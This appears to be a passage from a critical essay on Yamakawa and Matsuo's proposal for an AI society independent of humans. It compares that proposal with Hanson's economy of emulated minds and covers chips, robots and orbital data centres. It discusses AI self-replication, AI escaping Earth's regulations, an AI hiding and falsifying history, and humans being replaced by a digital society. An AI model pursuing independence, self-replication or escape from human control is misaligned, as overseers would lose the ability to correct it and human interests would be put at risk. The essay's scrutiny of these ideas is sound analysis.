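The agreement among runs A to D is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the four used OpenAI's models, and two of those used ChatGPT 4. The models also rated the four conditions together, in order of decreasing help, so they may simply have given a rising series of numbers. Yamakawa worked out how the levels corresponded to years only after run A, so that run's forecast of a century is partly his interpretation.

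The published ChatGPT prompt describes the two conditions without support identically, except for their labels, "No-E" and "No-S". The conversations were in Japanese, so this may be a translation error. If the Japanese prompt also described them identically, ChatGPT had little basis for rating space as harder than Earth.

The dates are also wrong. Yamakawa writes that he did all the runs on 19 July 2023, but Google did not release Gemini until December 2023. The mistake doesn't invalidate the ratings, but it leaves readers unsure which version of Gemini produced them.

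Gemini may have misunderstood the task in Run E. It seems more likely to have mixed up the four conditions when it filled in the table than to have read 5 as the easiest level, because self-replication had a high rating and that reading should have given it a low one. If the conditions were mixed up, the typical rating of 2.5 for space would belong to full human support, which would roughly match the several decades in the other runs. Only repeating the test could confirm this, but the two Gemini runs gave opposite answers, which is a reason to distrust both.

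Even accurate ratings would not show how long full independence would take, because an AI society would have to wait for the last essential technology. If each of 21 technologies independently had a 90% chance of being ready by a certain date, the chance that all of them were ready would be 0.9²¹, or about 11%.

Yamakawa himself warns against trusting the forecasts too much. He adds that human predictions without clear logic may be no more credible. That's fair, but one can at least ask human forecasters for their reasons and check them.

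### Would space make independence easier?

Despite this warning, Yamakawa uses run E to argue that AI might become self-sufficient faster in space. Solar energy is plentiful there, and AI would compete less with people for resources. He thinks the environment is stable and has few causes of malfunction, so systems could learn to diagnose and repair themselves quickly. Without people nearby, AI could also set its own ethical standards, avoid Earth's regulations and experiment with less risk to humans.

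Yamakawa's point about energy is sound, but the one about stability is not, because Yamakawa says that temperatures near Earth vary little and then lists temperature changes among the main causes of malfunction. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) describes much harsher conditions. Radiation damages chips, debris can puncture cooling systems, and repeated heating and cooling weakens soldered joints. A 5-kilowatt computing unit that loses its coolant could use up a 25°C safety margin in about a minute.

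Turyshev, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimated the upkeep of an orbital data centre that delivers one megawatt of computing power. The data centre would weigh about 50 to 75 tonnes and need roughly 400 service operations and 5.3 to 9 tonnes of supplies every year. His numbers are planning assumptions, since nobody has operated such a facility.

Most of the operations are planned replacements, many of them technology upgrades. Only about 70 a year deal with failed or worn-out parts. A society could therefore avoid a lot of work by keeping its old computers, although older parts fail more often. But Yamakawa also wants the society to keep designing better hardware, which would mean frequent replacement.

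Robots would have to do nearly all of this work. Remote-controlled robots have already replaced parts on spacecraft, but Turyshev rates the readiness of robots that repair other robots at only 2 to 4 on a scale where 9 means proven in use. He wants robots to need outside help in no more than one operation in 1,000, and considers it highly likely that the first generation will miss this target. Making simple parts in orbit could reduce the tonnage shipped from Earth, but he calls chip production there "an extremely ambitious separate industry". A station that made 90% of its supplies by weight would still depend on Earth if its chips were in the other 10%.

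Google's first test satellite for its orbital computing project carries four AI chips, and its solar panels supply about one kilowatt, a thousandth of the power in Turyshev's example. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*, Google thinks orbital computing could become feasible around 2035 if launch costs, now between $1,500 and $2,900 per kilogram, fall to about $200.

SpaceX has much larger plans, and in November 2026 the US government authorised it to launch up to a million satellites for orbital data centres (Digital Journal, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*, 2026). SpaceX needed permission, which is a problem for Yamakawa's claim that AI in space would be free of Earth's laws. AI systems might ignore those laws, but they would first have to stop depending on Earth.

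### Chips and power

On Earth, AI depends on people most heavily for its chips. A new Samsung factory in Texas is expected to make 50,000 wafers a month and create 3,500 jobs, according to Tom's Hardware's *US chip fabs face massive 157,000 worker shortfall*. The shortfall in the title is projected for the whole US chip industry in 2030. In AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026), the head of TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, says the company's biggest shortage is talent.

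Labour shortages show that chipmakers still need people, but not how hard those people would be to replace. Cotra and Timothy Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, disagree about this in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because experienced workers know many things that aren't written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing defects. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could recover much of it by trial and error.

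Both arguments seem right. A shortage of experts makes automation more profitable, but an AI can learn from experts only while they are still around or if somebody has recorded what they do. Trial and error would also be slow if each experiment needed a working factory.

Electricity depends on people too. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that companies can't wire, cool or commission data centres without electricians, pipefitters, welders and other workers. Solar panels can run for a long time with little attention, but somebody still has to build and connect them.

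### Repairing a data centre

Diagnosis has made more progress than repair. Google's HardwareDx uses test results, sensor readings and a machine's layout to predict which of its replaceable parts are faulty. A machine can have more than 100 such parts. More than 95% of the parts HardwareDx flags are faulty, and it finds more than 95% of the faulty ones. Wen and colleagues report that it reduced downtime by 18.3% on one type of AI machine and 16.1% on another.

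A technician then makes the repair. If the machine keeps failing, human experts take over the diagnosis. The system learned partly from faults that experts had labelled, and collecting these labels takes many months for each type of machine. Transferring knowledge from older hardware reduces the need for new labels, but people supplied much of that knowledge too.

Companies have begun testing robots on simple physical tasks in data centres. According to tbreak, Meta has been testing a pair of two-armed robots on cabling in Iowa since June 2025. Other machines switch servers off and on, or take out components and put them back. They are slower than technicians and may have to stop to recharge. An inventory robot that Meta is also testing for inspections can't tell red indicator lights from green ones. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports that people supervise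 the cabling trials. Microsoft, which has built basic robots for data centre networks, considers a fully self-maintaining data centre "many years away".

A data centre needs few people on site. Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an estimate of 15 to 300 workers for a typical AI data centre. Meta expects its Hyperion site in Louisiana to create 1,000 permanent jobs, compared with 7,500 during construction. But these figures leave out everyone who makes the chips, mines the materials and maintains the power grid. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, so removing every technician from a data centre would barely reduce that number.

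### How soon could robots take over?

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, by which she means it could keep increasing its numbers if every human died. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly poor control, which better AI could fix. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just the right force, and human bodies can work for decades and heal small injuries. He also expects companies to keep choosing cheap, specialised robots that do 99% of a job and leave the rest to a person. Such robots could make a factory very productive, but it would still need people.

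The number of working robots depends heavily on how long each one lasts. Suppose companies make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double production every year. In the tenth year they will make about 5.1 million. If each robot lasts five years, nearly 10 million will be working at the end of that year, but if each lasts only a week before going back to the factory, only about 100,000 will be working at any time. The number of robots sold is therefore a poor measure of progress unless we also know how long they last and whether other robots can repair them.

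Independence could also come in stages. People wearing cameras and earpieces could do the physical work while AI told them what to do. Lee expects this to be technically possible at least a decade before robots can replace people, but he thinks it would still take tens of millions of workers in mines, in forests and on power lines around the world. An AI society at this stage would no longer need human expertise, but people could still refuse to work for it.

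### Which of the 21 technologies have advanced?

Learning and adaptation have advanced most since Yamakawa made his list. He expected this, because software research doesn't have to wait for physical experiments and AI can use each improvement to look for the next. Agents have also become much better at communicating with one another. Their ethical judgement is harder to assess, since agents can cooperate well on something people don't want.

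Hardware self-diagnosis has moved from research into daily use, and self-repair is being tested on simple tasks. Recognition has improved, but touch is still weak. Manufacturing, spare parts and resource acquisition still depend on a vast human workforce, and no AI system can build its own hardware from raw materials. Self-replication and resource acquisition are probably among the hardest of these technologies to achieve, as runs A to D predicted, even if the dates in those runs mean little.

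### The factory-sized organism

For full self-replication, Yamakawa returns to the factory-sized organism he and Matsuo had proposed, which would be large enough to make its own chips. Unlike von Neumann's design, it would also have to find its own power and materials. Yamakawa compares it to organisms that adapted to harsh environments by growing larger, and suggests that such life might develop naturally in space.

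On this view, the society's "body" would be all of its mines, factories, robots and power stations, and individual agents would be programs running inside it. A program could copy itself within the body in minutes, but the body would reproduce only by building another complete set of equipment.

An AI society would probably need more than one factory to maintain itself. A chip factory doesn't make its own lithography machines, and the companies that build those machines buy parts from many others. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that individual robots probably won't be able to replicate themselves, but that a whole array of factories together might. If so, the organism would be more like an industrial economy than a single factory.

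Forethought also roughly estimates how fast such a system could grow. US manufacturers own physical capital worth about twice what they produce in a year, so if all their output went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought thinks better management by AI and round-the-clock work could cut this to about a year. However, the estimate assumes that robots can already do all the physical work. The world's robot stock most recently took six years to double.

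Slow hardware growth would limit runaway copying. Once copies had filled every available computer, they could multiply only as fast as the society built new computers. But lost hardware would also be slow to replace. If the society had only one chip factory, a fire there could leave it unable to replace worn-out chips for years, so it would need at least two factories, preferably far apart.

The organism might not always have to be so large. Bacteria build complete copies of themselves from simple chemicals without a factory. Cotra suggests that AI might eventually run in microscopic machines that copy themselves in a similar way within hours, using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find a solution like this, but thinks it could take decades to develop.

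## Comparison with Robin Hanson's economy of emulated minds

Yamakawa and the economist Robin Hanson differ on what would determine which programs run once programs fill every available computer. In Yamakawa's proposal, the society activates only the members it needs. Hanson expects market competition to settle this. Anyone who could earn more from another copy than it cost to run would make one, and the population would grow until the extra earnings were gone. Hanson's digital minds are emulations, but most of the economics would apply to any program that can do a person's job.

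### Copying until wages fall

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) assumed that human-level AI is so hard to design that engineers will learn to copy a brain first. They would need a good model of small parts such as synapses and cells, a scan of how one particular brain connects them, and a fast enough computer. They wouldn't need to understand the brain as a whole, just as a programmer can move software to a new machine without knowing how all of it works.

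Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. When somebody offers to pay for a copy, she might agree if the copy would have a life worth living, which depends mainly on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are high enough, the copy could even start in debt and pay for its own brain and body. The same reasoning applies to the next copy, so willing lawyers would keep copying themselves until the wage fell to the lowest level that any of them would accept. Even if most lawyers refused, a few willing ones would be enough to lower the wage this far, and a large share of all lawyers could then be copies of one person.

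Copies need no childhood or schooling, so their numbers could grow as fast as factories made hardware and investors offered loans. Hanson thinks this would make Darwinian selection a powerful influence on human values again. He considers falling birth rates a temporary effect of rapid change, and mentions the Hutterites, a religious group that averaged nine children per family over a century, as the kind of minority that might eventually dominate. Among emulations this could happen much sooner, and lenders would speed it up by looking for capable people willing to work for very little.

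Hanson, however, expects selection to favour lineages that earn the highest long-term return on their investments, including their investments in new copies, rather than those that copy themselves regardless of cost. Suppose a copy costs 1 to run. A lineage that makes copies only if they will earn at least 3 leaves profitable work to others. One that makes copies that earn 0.9 loses 0.1 on each and eventually runs out of money. Both lose to a lineage that makes a copy whenever the copy will pay for itself. Such copying is more restrained than the exponential self-replication that Yamakawa blames for conflict, but it still leaves workers earning little more than they cost to run.

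Attitudes to death would change too. An emulation that ran out of money would lose its hardware. Hanson expects successful emulations to treat this much as people treat being too drunk to remember a party, because they would lose only their experiences since the last copy. Yamakawa expects the fear of death to decline because dormancy is reversible, whereas Hanson expects it to decline because emulations without it take more profitable risks.

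### Growth when machines can do human work

A few years later, Hanson put machine workers into a standard model of economic growth. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) covers any machine that can replace a person, whether it is an emulation or an AI that engineers designed. Output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ,

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers that help workers, and K is all other capital, including factories and education. Labour consists of human workers and machines that can do the same jobs.

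At first, machine workers cost more than they can earn, so nobody builds them. Computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output per person. As computers get cheaper, machine workers become a good investment, and investors add them until the return is the same as on other computers. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices.

Let a be the growth rate of technology, h the growth rate of the human population and p the rate at which computer prices fall. Before machines replace workers, the economy's steady growth rate is

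(a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ).

Afterwards, labour is something that factories can make, so α joins γ:

(a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ).

Hanson chose values he considered conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, a = 1% and h = 1.5%, with computer prices halving every two years, which makes p about 34.7%. With these values, the economy doubles every 16 years under the first formula (4.3% growth a year) and every 18 months under the second (45%).

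The number of machine workers has to grow faster than output, because output per worker is falling. Adding the two rates gives about 80% a year, so the machine population doubles roughly every ten months while the wage halves every two years. If some jobs remain exclusively human, for instance because customers see a human waiter as a sign of status, growth is slower. When those jobs receive a share of 0.05 instead of zero, the doubling time is 27 months, and human wages rise with the economy.

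Machines could take over jobs gradually if people have a larger advantage over them in some jobs than in others. Suppose jobs are ranked by the size of this advantage, and it is three times as large three quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up. If output per person grows by 22% a year, machines could then go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years.

The model leaves out several things that would slow growth. It assumes that capital never wears out and that new machines are available instantly, though real chip factories take years to build. Hanson defended the high growth rates partly by extrapolating the history of the world economy, which gave a median date of around 2025 for a change to a doubling time of one to two years. That change has not happened, and the world economy still grows by about 3% a year. Hanson warned that the date was very uncertain,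 and the model doesn't depend on it.

### Clans, task copies and slow retirement

*The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson's book about emulations, or "ems", describes the resulting society in much more detail. Most ems are copied from fewer than a thousand people, and the copies of each person form a clan. A typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. The economy doubles every month or so, and the whole era might last only a year or two, which a typical em would experience as a thousand years or more.

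Hanson had already explained in 1994 why so few people might supply so many workers. The first emulations would have the most experience and a proven record by the time others arrived, so billions of copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost every kind of job. He also calculated that, with the mechanical nanocomputers some engineers then hoped to build, a body 7 millimetres tall could hold a brain that ran 260 times as fast as a human one on about 16 watts. Hanson thought billions of them could share a high-rise if it had enough power and cooling, but even a billion would use 16 gigawatts, about as much as 16 large nuclear reactors produce.

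Many ems in the book are short-lived copies that Hanson calls spurs. Suppose an em lawyer has ten contracts to check in an afternoon. She makes ten copies of herself, each with all her training and knowledge of the client, and each copy checks one contract. After reporting back, the copies end or retire, and she remembers none of their work.

Retirement can be cheap because the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. If running a lawyer at full speed costs 1 unit an hour, running her at a thousandth of that speed costs 0.001 units an hour, or 0.72 units for a 30-day month. If her savings double every month along with the economy, a fund of 0.72 units can pay for the month and still be worth 0.72 at the end of it. Less than the cost of one working hour would then support her for as long as that growth continued. However, she would think no faster than an ordinary human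 and could do little to protect herself if the working ems stopped honouring her savings.

### A worked example

A simple example shows how far copying would go. Suppose that when N copies work in some trade, each earns a wage of

50 × √(1,000 / N),

and that running a copy costs 1, including the repayments on its hardware. Suppose also that the wage equals what the last copy adds to output, as in Hanson's model. Whatever the workers don't receive then goes to the owners of land, factories and other capital.

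| Copies | Wage | Gain from adding one copy | Surplus of all copies together | Income of other owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | About 49 | 49,000 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 5 | About 4 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| 625,000 | 2 | About 1 | 625,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 2,500,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2,500,000 |

Copying is profitable until there are 2.5 million copies and the wage has fallen to 1. The wage then only just covers a copy's costs, but the owners of capital receive five times as much as they did with 100,000 copies. This is why Hanson can predict both low wages and great wealth, and why he thinks it is so important that people own capital before the change begins.

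A thrifty society might decide to stop at 100,000 copies. The wage would be 5, and anyone who added a copy would gain 4. The other members would lose only 0.000025 each, or 2.5 altogether, so no individual would have much reason to object. The temptation would also last a long time, because the wage would still be above 3.5 after another 100,000 copies.

Hanson's markets do contain one source of restraint, since he suggests that a family of copies might centralise decisions about copying to keep its prices up. A single clan that controlled this whole trade would do best to stop at 625,000 copies, where their combined surplus is greatest. But that is more than six times the thrifty number, and the clan would keep to it only while no rival could do the same work.

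A tax could enforce the lower number. If the society charged 4 for every running copy, a copy would cost 5 in total, and copying would stop being profitable at 100,000 copies. In 1994, Hanson proposed taxing emulations and copies, though to compensate people who lost their wages, not to save resources. He also expected that without a world government or strong agreements between countries, a ban on emulations would only move them elsewhere. A copying tax would have the same weakness.

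So Yamakawa's society can't rely on a market like Hanson's to keep it thrifty. It needs someone who can count the copies, charge for them or shut them down, and prevent outsiders from taking over. The common goal might reduce the temptation, since members who cared only about that goal would not want the extra 4 for themselves. But a member might sincerely believe that one more copy of itself would serve the goal.

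### The two societies side by side

| | Hanson's emulation economy | Yamakawa's digital society |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Copies of particular people, in a small number of large clans | Agents that the society designs |
| Source of their motives | Human values, which selection then changes | One common goal, from which each agent derives its own |
| How work reaches members | Wages, loans and contracts | The society activates members for tasks |
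| What limits their numbers | The cost of running a copy | What the society needs |
| What happens to idle copies | They end, or retire and run slowly | They go dormant, and the society can restart them |
| How they settle conflicts | Law, contracts and pressure from lenders and clans | A third agent gives a binding ruling |
| How humans live | On income from capital, mostly without working | Perhaps with the society's support, if its goal includes them |

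The difference in motives has the largest consequences. Hanson begins with people as they are and lets selection change them, so his society doesn't need a written goal that stays right forever, but nobody controls how its values change. He expects emulations to give up luxuries that don't make them more productive, and to lose much of the wish for children, because an adult copy is a better investment. Yamakawa would avoid this drift by fixing the goal, but his society then depends on having chosen it well.

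Hanson thinks members with conflicting interests can live together if they need one another. A bank might refuse to lend to an emulation if any copy in its family had deliberately defaulted, which would give every copy a reason to watch the others. The law could also hold a whole family responsible for one copy's crimes, and families could insure against this. Yamakawa's system is more vulnerable to a member that lies because it requires members to reveal their goals, which none of Hanson's methods do.

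When asked whether emulations might seize everything by force, Hanson compares them with short people. Short people could in theory kill all the tall people, but they have tall friends, and they would then have to worry that blond people might be next. He notes that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he would let emulations live, work and borrow alongside everybody else, and he thinks treating them as property would be especially unwise. The comparison is reassuring about groups with roughly equal abilities and no easy way to organise, but less so about a clan of a billion copies who think alike and run a thousand times faster than the people whose property they might take.

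### Task copies and on-demand members

Hanson's task copies are the closest thing in his economy to Yamakawa's on-demand members. Both start when there is work and stop when it is done, and neither has to be raised, trained or kept busy. In both cases, whether an individual stays active depends on whether someone else judges it useful.

The main difference is what happens to the hardware when a task copy finishes. In the emulation economy, somebody else will want it as long as another copy could earn more than it costs to run. On-demand copying therefore makes the economy more productive without shrinking it. Yamakawa's society would have to leave the freed hardware idle or not build it at all.

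Yamakawa's dormant agents can return with their old state and build on what they learned, whereas the knowledge of Hanson's task copies is lost when they end, unless they have reported it. A copy that retires instead keeps its memories and goes on experiencing things, but it has to pay to keep running. Dormant agents use almost no resources, so a society could keep far more of them than retired copies.

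Yamakawa has made little use of the economics in Hanson's *The Age of Em*. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* cites the book once, in a passage about redesigning social, economic and political systems to protect human dignity and rights. Another passage discusses what could destabilise a society of superintelligent systems and mentions scarce resources, but does not cite the book. Hanson's argument about population would be more useful there, because it describes how a society of peaceful, law-abiding digital minds could grow to the limit of its resources without anyone wanting that result.

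### Criticisms and Hanson's replies

The most obvious problem is that Hanson assumed in 1994 that emulations would come before human-level AI. AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Hanson also wrote that the age of emulations would end once human-level AI was available at a competitive hardware cost, so if AI comes first, that age may never begin.

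This criticism doesn't affect Hanson's growth model, which doesn't depend on how the machines work, but it does undermine his predictions about psychology. He predicted that workers would value life even when it is hard, because people who didn't would refuse to make copies of themselves. But a company can run a million copies of an AI agent whether or not the agent values its life or anything else. Hanson's idea of the clan may still apply in a different form, to all the running copies of one AI model.

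In 1998, while Hanson was circulating an early version of the growth paper, Joe Jenkins asked on a mailing list why it assumed that the machines would be slaves. Hanson (1998) replied in *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* that it made no such assumption and that the results would be the same either way. He is right about growth and wages, since an investor compares a machine's earnings with its cost whether the investor lends to the machine or owns it. But the difference matters to the machines, because in the worked example with 100,000 copies, each copy would keep its surplus of 4 only if it were free. Otherwise the surplus would go to its owner.

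Jenkins also doubted that minds would accept thousands of copies of themselves, but conceded that one willing mind would be enough. Another reader, Doug Bailey, asked why technology in the model improved at a fixed rate instead of responding to economic growth. Hanson replied that models in which it responds can produce a wider range of growth rates, and that economists agree less about how to build them. The published paper includes one such model as a variation. In it, reducing the share of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 there is no steady growth rate. This sensitivity is a good reason to prefer the simpler model, but also not to trust either model for exact numbers.

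In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), the ecologist Salvador Pueyo argues against the idea that people could live comfortably from capital. He imagines superintelligent firms in markets with almost no political limits, where selection favours the firms that grow fastest. One of his arguments is that food prices could rise faster than incomes, because most growth might take place in online services while food still required land and energy that the machines also needed. If a person's income tripled but food became ten times as expensive, she could buy only 30% as much food as before.

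Pueyo also thinks that firms that pay their owners would lose to firms that keep all their earnings. Suppose two firms of equal size both earn 45% a year, and one pays out 5 percentage points of this. After 20 years, the firm that pays its owners would be about half as large as the other. Its owners might not mind, because their firm, growing at 40% a year, would be more than 800 times its original size. The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about who controls the economy than as a claim that owners become poor, unless the larger firms use their advantage to drive up the price of food or change the law.

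Hanson's prediction about human wealth depends on people keeping a constant share of capital, so Pueyo is challenging that condition, not the mathematics. In 1994 Hanson relied on shared legal and financial institutions to protect that share, and recommended taxes if many people owned too little. Whether those institutions would still work when most of their users were machines is a political question outside the scope of both his models.

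Hanson still writes about related questions on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*. A September 2026 post is titled "Don't Other AIs", where "othering" means habitually treating a group as alien. The title fits his earlier advice to integrate emulations, which he had already extended to AI systems capable of wanting to revolt. But most of his posts that autumn were about culture. In October 2026 he warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find new ways, other than mass death and fragmentation, to make cultures adapt. This problem would be severe in Yamakawa's society, which would have no rivals to show it that its customs had stopped working. In the emulation economy, competition would create pressure to adapt, but it would also keep wages low.

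### Which model today's AI agents resemble

Today's AI agents start and stop on demand, as Yamakawa's members and Hanson's task copies would. Huge numbers are copies of a few models. Each works on whatever its user asked for, so they have no common goal. Nothing like thrift limits their numbers.

AI agents' capacity to multiply is growing quickly. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compared all the AI chips sold by mid-2025 with all those sold by mid-2026. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while computing power by a common measure grew only 2.6-fold. The figures differ because an agent on a long task must keep a lot of text in memory, so the size and speed of a chip's memory matter as well as how fast it calculates. The estimate assumes that each request draws on 262,000 tokens of stored text and adds about 1,000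 new ones.

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article, reports an estimate that total AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. It attributes about 73% of the capacity in mid-2026 to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which provided only half of the peak computing power. These capacities are theoretical, and in a check with one large model, the newest Blackwell systems achieved about half of what Epoch AI had calculated.

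A 4.6-fold increase in a year means doubling about every five and a half months, roughly twice as fast as the machine population in Hanson's growth model and far slower than the economy in *The Age of Em*. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the growth in total capacity. Replacing Nvidia's older H200 chip with the latest Blackwell chip increased capacity eightfold, but the next generation should increase it only about 2.2-fold.

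Demand for AI comes from people. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May, by a different method, that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand, such as the amount of text Google's AI services process, were growing about tenfold a year. Software engineers are the heaviest users, and Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI.

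Spending at AI companies is much higher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. The top tenth used at least $23,000 worth a day. Agents there complete nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work. Human researchers decide what is worth doing, and the company pays for the computers.

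Today's agents are much closer to Hanson's economy than to Yamakawa's society in how their numbers are determined. Companies run another agent when they expect it to be worth more than it costs. Computers don't sit idle when agents get cheaper, because lower costs make new uses worthwhile. Epoch AI expects demand to outpace supply and raise the price of the best models. The same should happen in the worked example while there are too few copies and each still earns more than it costs.

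An emulation chooses to copy itself, takes out a loan and lives on its wages. AI agents don't make that choice or own anything, and their earnings go to the companies that run or use them. Hanson's 2001 model allows for machines with owners, so it fits today's agents better than his story about the lawyer does. The rapid growth in capacity is evidence that people find agents useful, not that agents want to multiply. If customers stopped paying, most agents would stop running. But their numbers could grow without any human wanting more of them if agents could keep their earnings and spend them on running more copies of themselves.

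## What the proposal means for humans

People have power over today's AI agents because they pay to run them. In the future that Yamakawa and Matsuo proposed in 2023, humans would give up that power, and human welfare would depend on what digital life forms decided. Yamakawa and Matsuo called this handover a "life revolution" and wanted it to be gentle, partly because they thought people would refuse to help with a plan that was bad for them.

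### From mutual benefit to dependence

At first, people and AI would both benefit, because people would still have intellectual abilities that AI lacked. This would end once computers could fully reproduce human intelligence. People might remain useful for some physical work until robots surpassed the human body, or until digital life forms could control human bodies directly.

After that, only humans would benefit. Yamakawa and Matsuo compare this stage to commensalism, in which one species gains from another without helping or harming it, as barnacles do by riding on a whale. They admit that nothing would guarantee that this arrangement would last, even if the society started with values that favoured people.

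Comparing humans to barnacles on a whale seems too optimistic. A barnacle does a whale very little harm, but billions of people need land, water and energy that a digital society could use for itself. If losing those resources did the society significant harm, biologists would call the relationship parasitism. Yamakawa and Matsuo themselves point out that humans exterminate or suppress species they consider harmful. A society that used resources sparingly might leave plenty for people, but it would also have a reason to cut any use that didn't serve its common goal.

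Humans would think far too slowly to take part in the society's decisions. Yamakawa and Matsuo therefore want "digital sapiences" to speak for humans. These would be digital agents with human-like patterns inherited from human culture, bodies, brains and genomes. A digital sapience with the personality of a particular person would be an upload, much like one of Hanson's emulations. Having digital sapiences as members might help the society to keep caring about biological humans.

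However, Yamakawa and Matsuo expect digital sapiences to survive only as long as they contribute to the society's development. If one spent a tenth of its time on human concerns, such as grief or visits to organic relatives, an otherwise identical agent that spent none would get about 11% more work done. The digital sapience could compete by becoming less human, but that would make it a worse advocate for humans. Yamakawa and Matsuo list as unsolved how digital sapiences could keep proving their worth and whether they would be ready by the time digital life forms were.

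### Three of Tegmark's scenarios

Yamakawa and Matsuo divide the transition into three stages taken from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017). The book describes 12 possible futures, which Conn (2017) briefly defines in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. Yamakawa and Matsuo also cite a survey that asked people which future they preferred.

| Scenario | What it means for humans | Rank in the survey | Role in the life revolution |
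|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads live in peace, with a guaranteed income and no private property | 1st | None |
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live in peace because of property rights | 2nd | First stage |
| Protector god | A nearly all-powerful AI makes people happy but hides so well that many doubt it exists | 3rd | Second stage |
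| Descendants | AI replaces humans but gives them a graceful exit, so they see it as a worthy child | 5th | Final stage |

Yamakawa and Matsuo reject the most popular scenario because it assumes that people have no incentive to create superintelligence, an assumption they find unrealistic during a race to develop AI. They think people might be relatively willing to accept the other three scenarios one after another.

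The survey gives this little support. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports answers from the first 14,866 people who took it, but anyone could take part online. Because the survey accompanied Tegmark's book, the respondents were probably unusually interested in AI. They were also choosing a society to live in, not a step towards another one. Someone who likes the libertarian utopia because people keep their property there might object strongly to it as preparation for their replacement. Each stage is also less popular than the one before.

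The second stage would be hard to reach from the first. People in the libertarian utopia know that superintelligences exist, since they live alongside them. For many of their descendants to doubt it, the AI would have to vanish from public life and probably falsify a great deal of history.

In the last stage, humanity could end as a living species. Yamakawa and Matsuo think humans are more likely to survive if digital sapiences can persuade the society that humans are worth keeping. But they acknowledge they haven't dispelled the discomfort of a future in which only human-like patterns in computers remain.

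### Does the survival of life require humans to yield?

The moral argument for the handover is that life should continue and that a digital society would sustain it better than humans would, so humans should let that society rule. Even if both premises are right, the conclusion depends on what one wants to survive. Suppose humans have a 70% chance of lasting another thousand years if they stay in charge, and a digital society would have a 90% chance if it took over. Someone who wants any kind of intelligent life to continue should prefer the handover. But someone who wants *people* to continue also has to consider the probability, q, that the society would keep them alive. People would then survive with a probability of 0.9 × q, which is better than 70% only if q is above about 78%. Yamakawa and Matsuo give no reason to think it would be that high.

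Yamakawa and Matsuo's best moral argument is that our concern for others could grow to include all life, both biological and digital. People once protected mainly their families, then their nations, and later humanity as a whole. If digital agents could suffer or have good lives, it would be hard to justify ignoring them just because they run on chips.

We can protect others, such as elephants, without letting them rule. People who came to care about all of humanity didn't have to stop caring about their families. Widening our concern adds to the group we protect, whereas the final stage of the life revolution might remove humans from that group.

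Yamakawa and Matsuo also appeal to a line in the *Shiji*, an ancient Chinese history, about successful people leaving once their work is done. They find beauty in humanity choosing to do the same. But a retiring official goes on living and gives up only his own post. A generation that handed over the world would be deciding for everyone born later, who might be unable to reverse the decision.

*The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) opposes giving way to AI, though it acknowledges that standing in AI's way can look selfish if AI becomes better than people at nearly everything. Ability alone doesn't give anyone a right to rule. A surgeon may know far more about medicine than her patients, but she still needs their consent to operate. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) considers "AI successionists", some of whom oppose cruelty to humans but are open to digital species replacing them.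 Its concern is that humanity has largely set its own goals until now, and an ideology could persuade people to give this up.

### Would an archive be enough?

If the survival of information is what matters, it might not matter whether any people survive. Yamakawa and Matsuo require the information to remain in use and withstand damage, so a forgotten vault of human DNA would not be enough. But a digital society could meet these requirements with no people alive if it kept human genomes, books and films and consulted them now and then.

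The proposal's argument for thrift even favours archiving human genomes over keeping billions of people alive, since by its standards living humans are a wasteful way to preserve information. A human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, while a living person needs food and shelter for decades.

Only some of human culture would be worth storing. Yamakawa and Matsuo are especially concerned with information that helps life survive changes in its environment, which would include the recipe for a vaccine but might not include a love song.

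### Human labour as leverage

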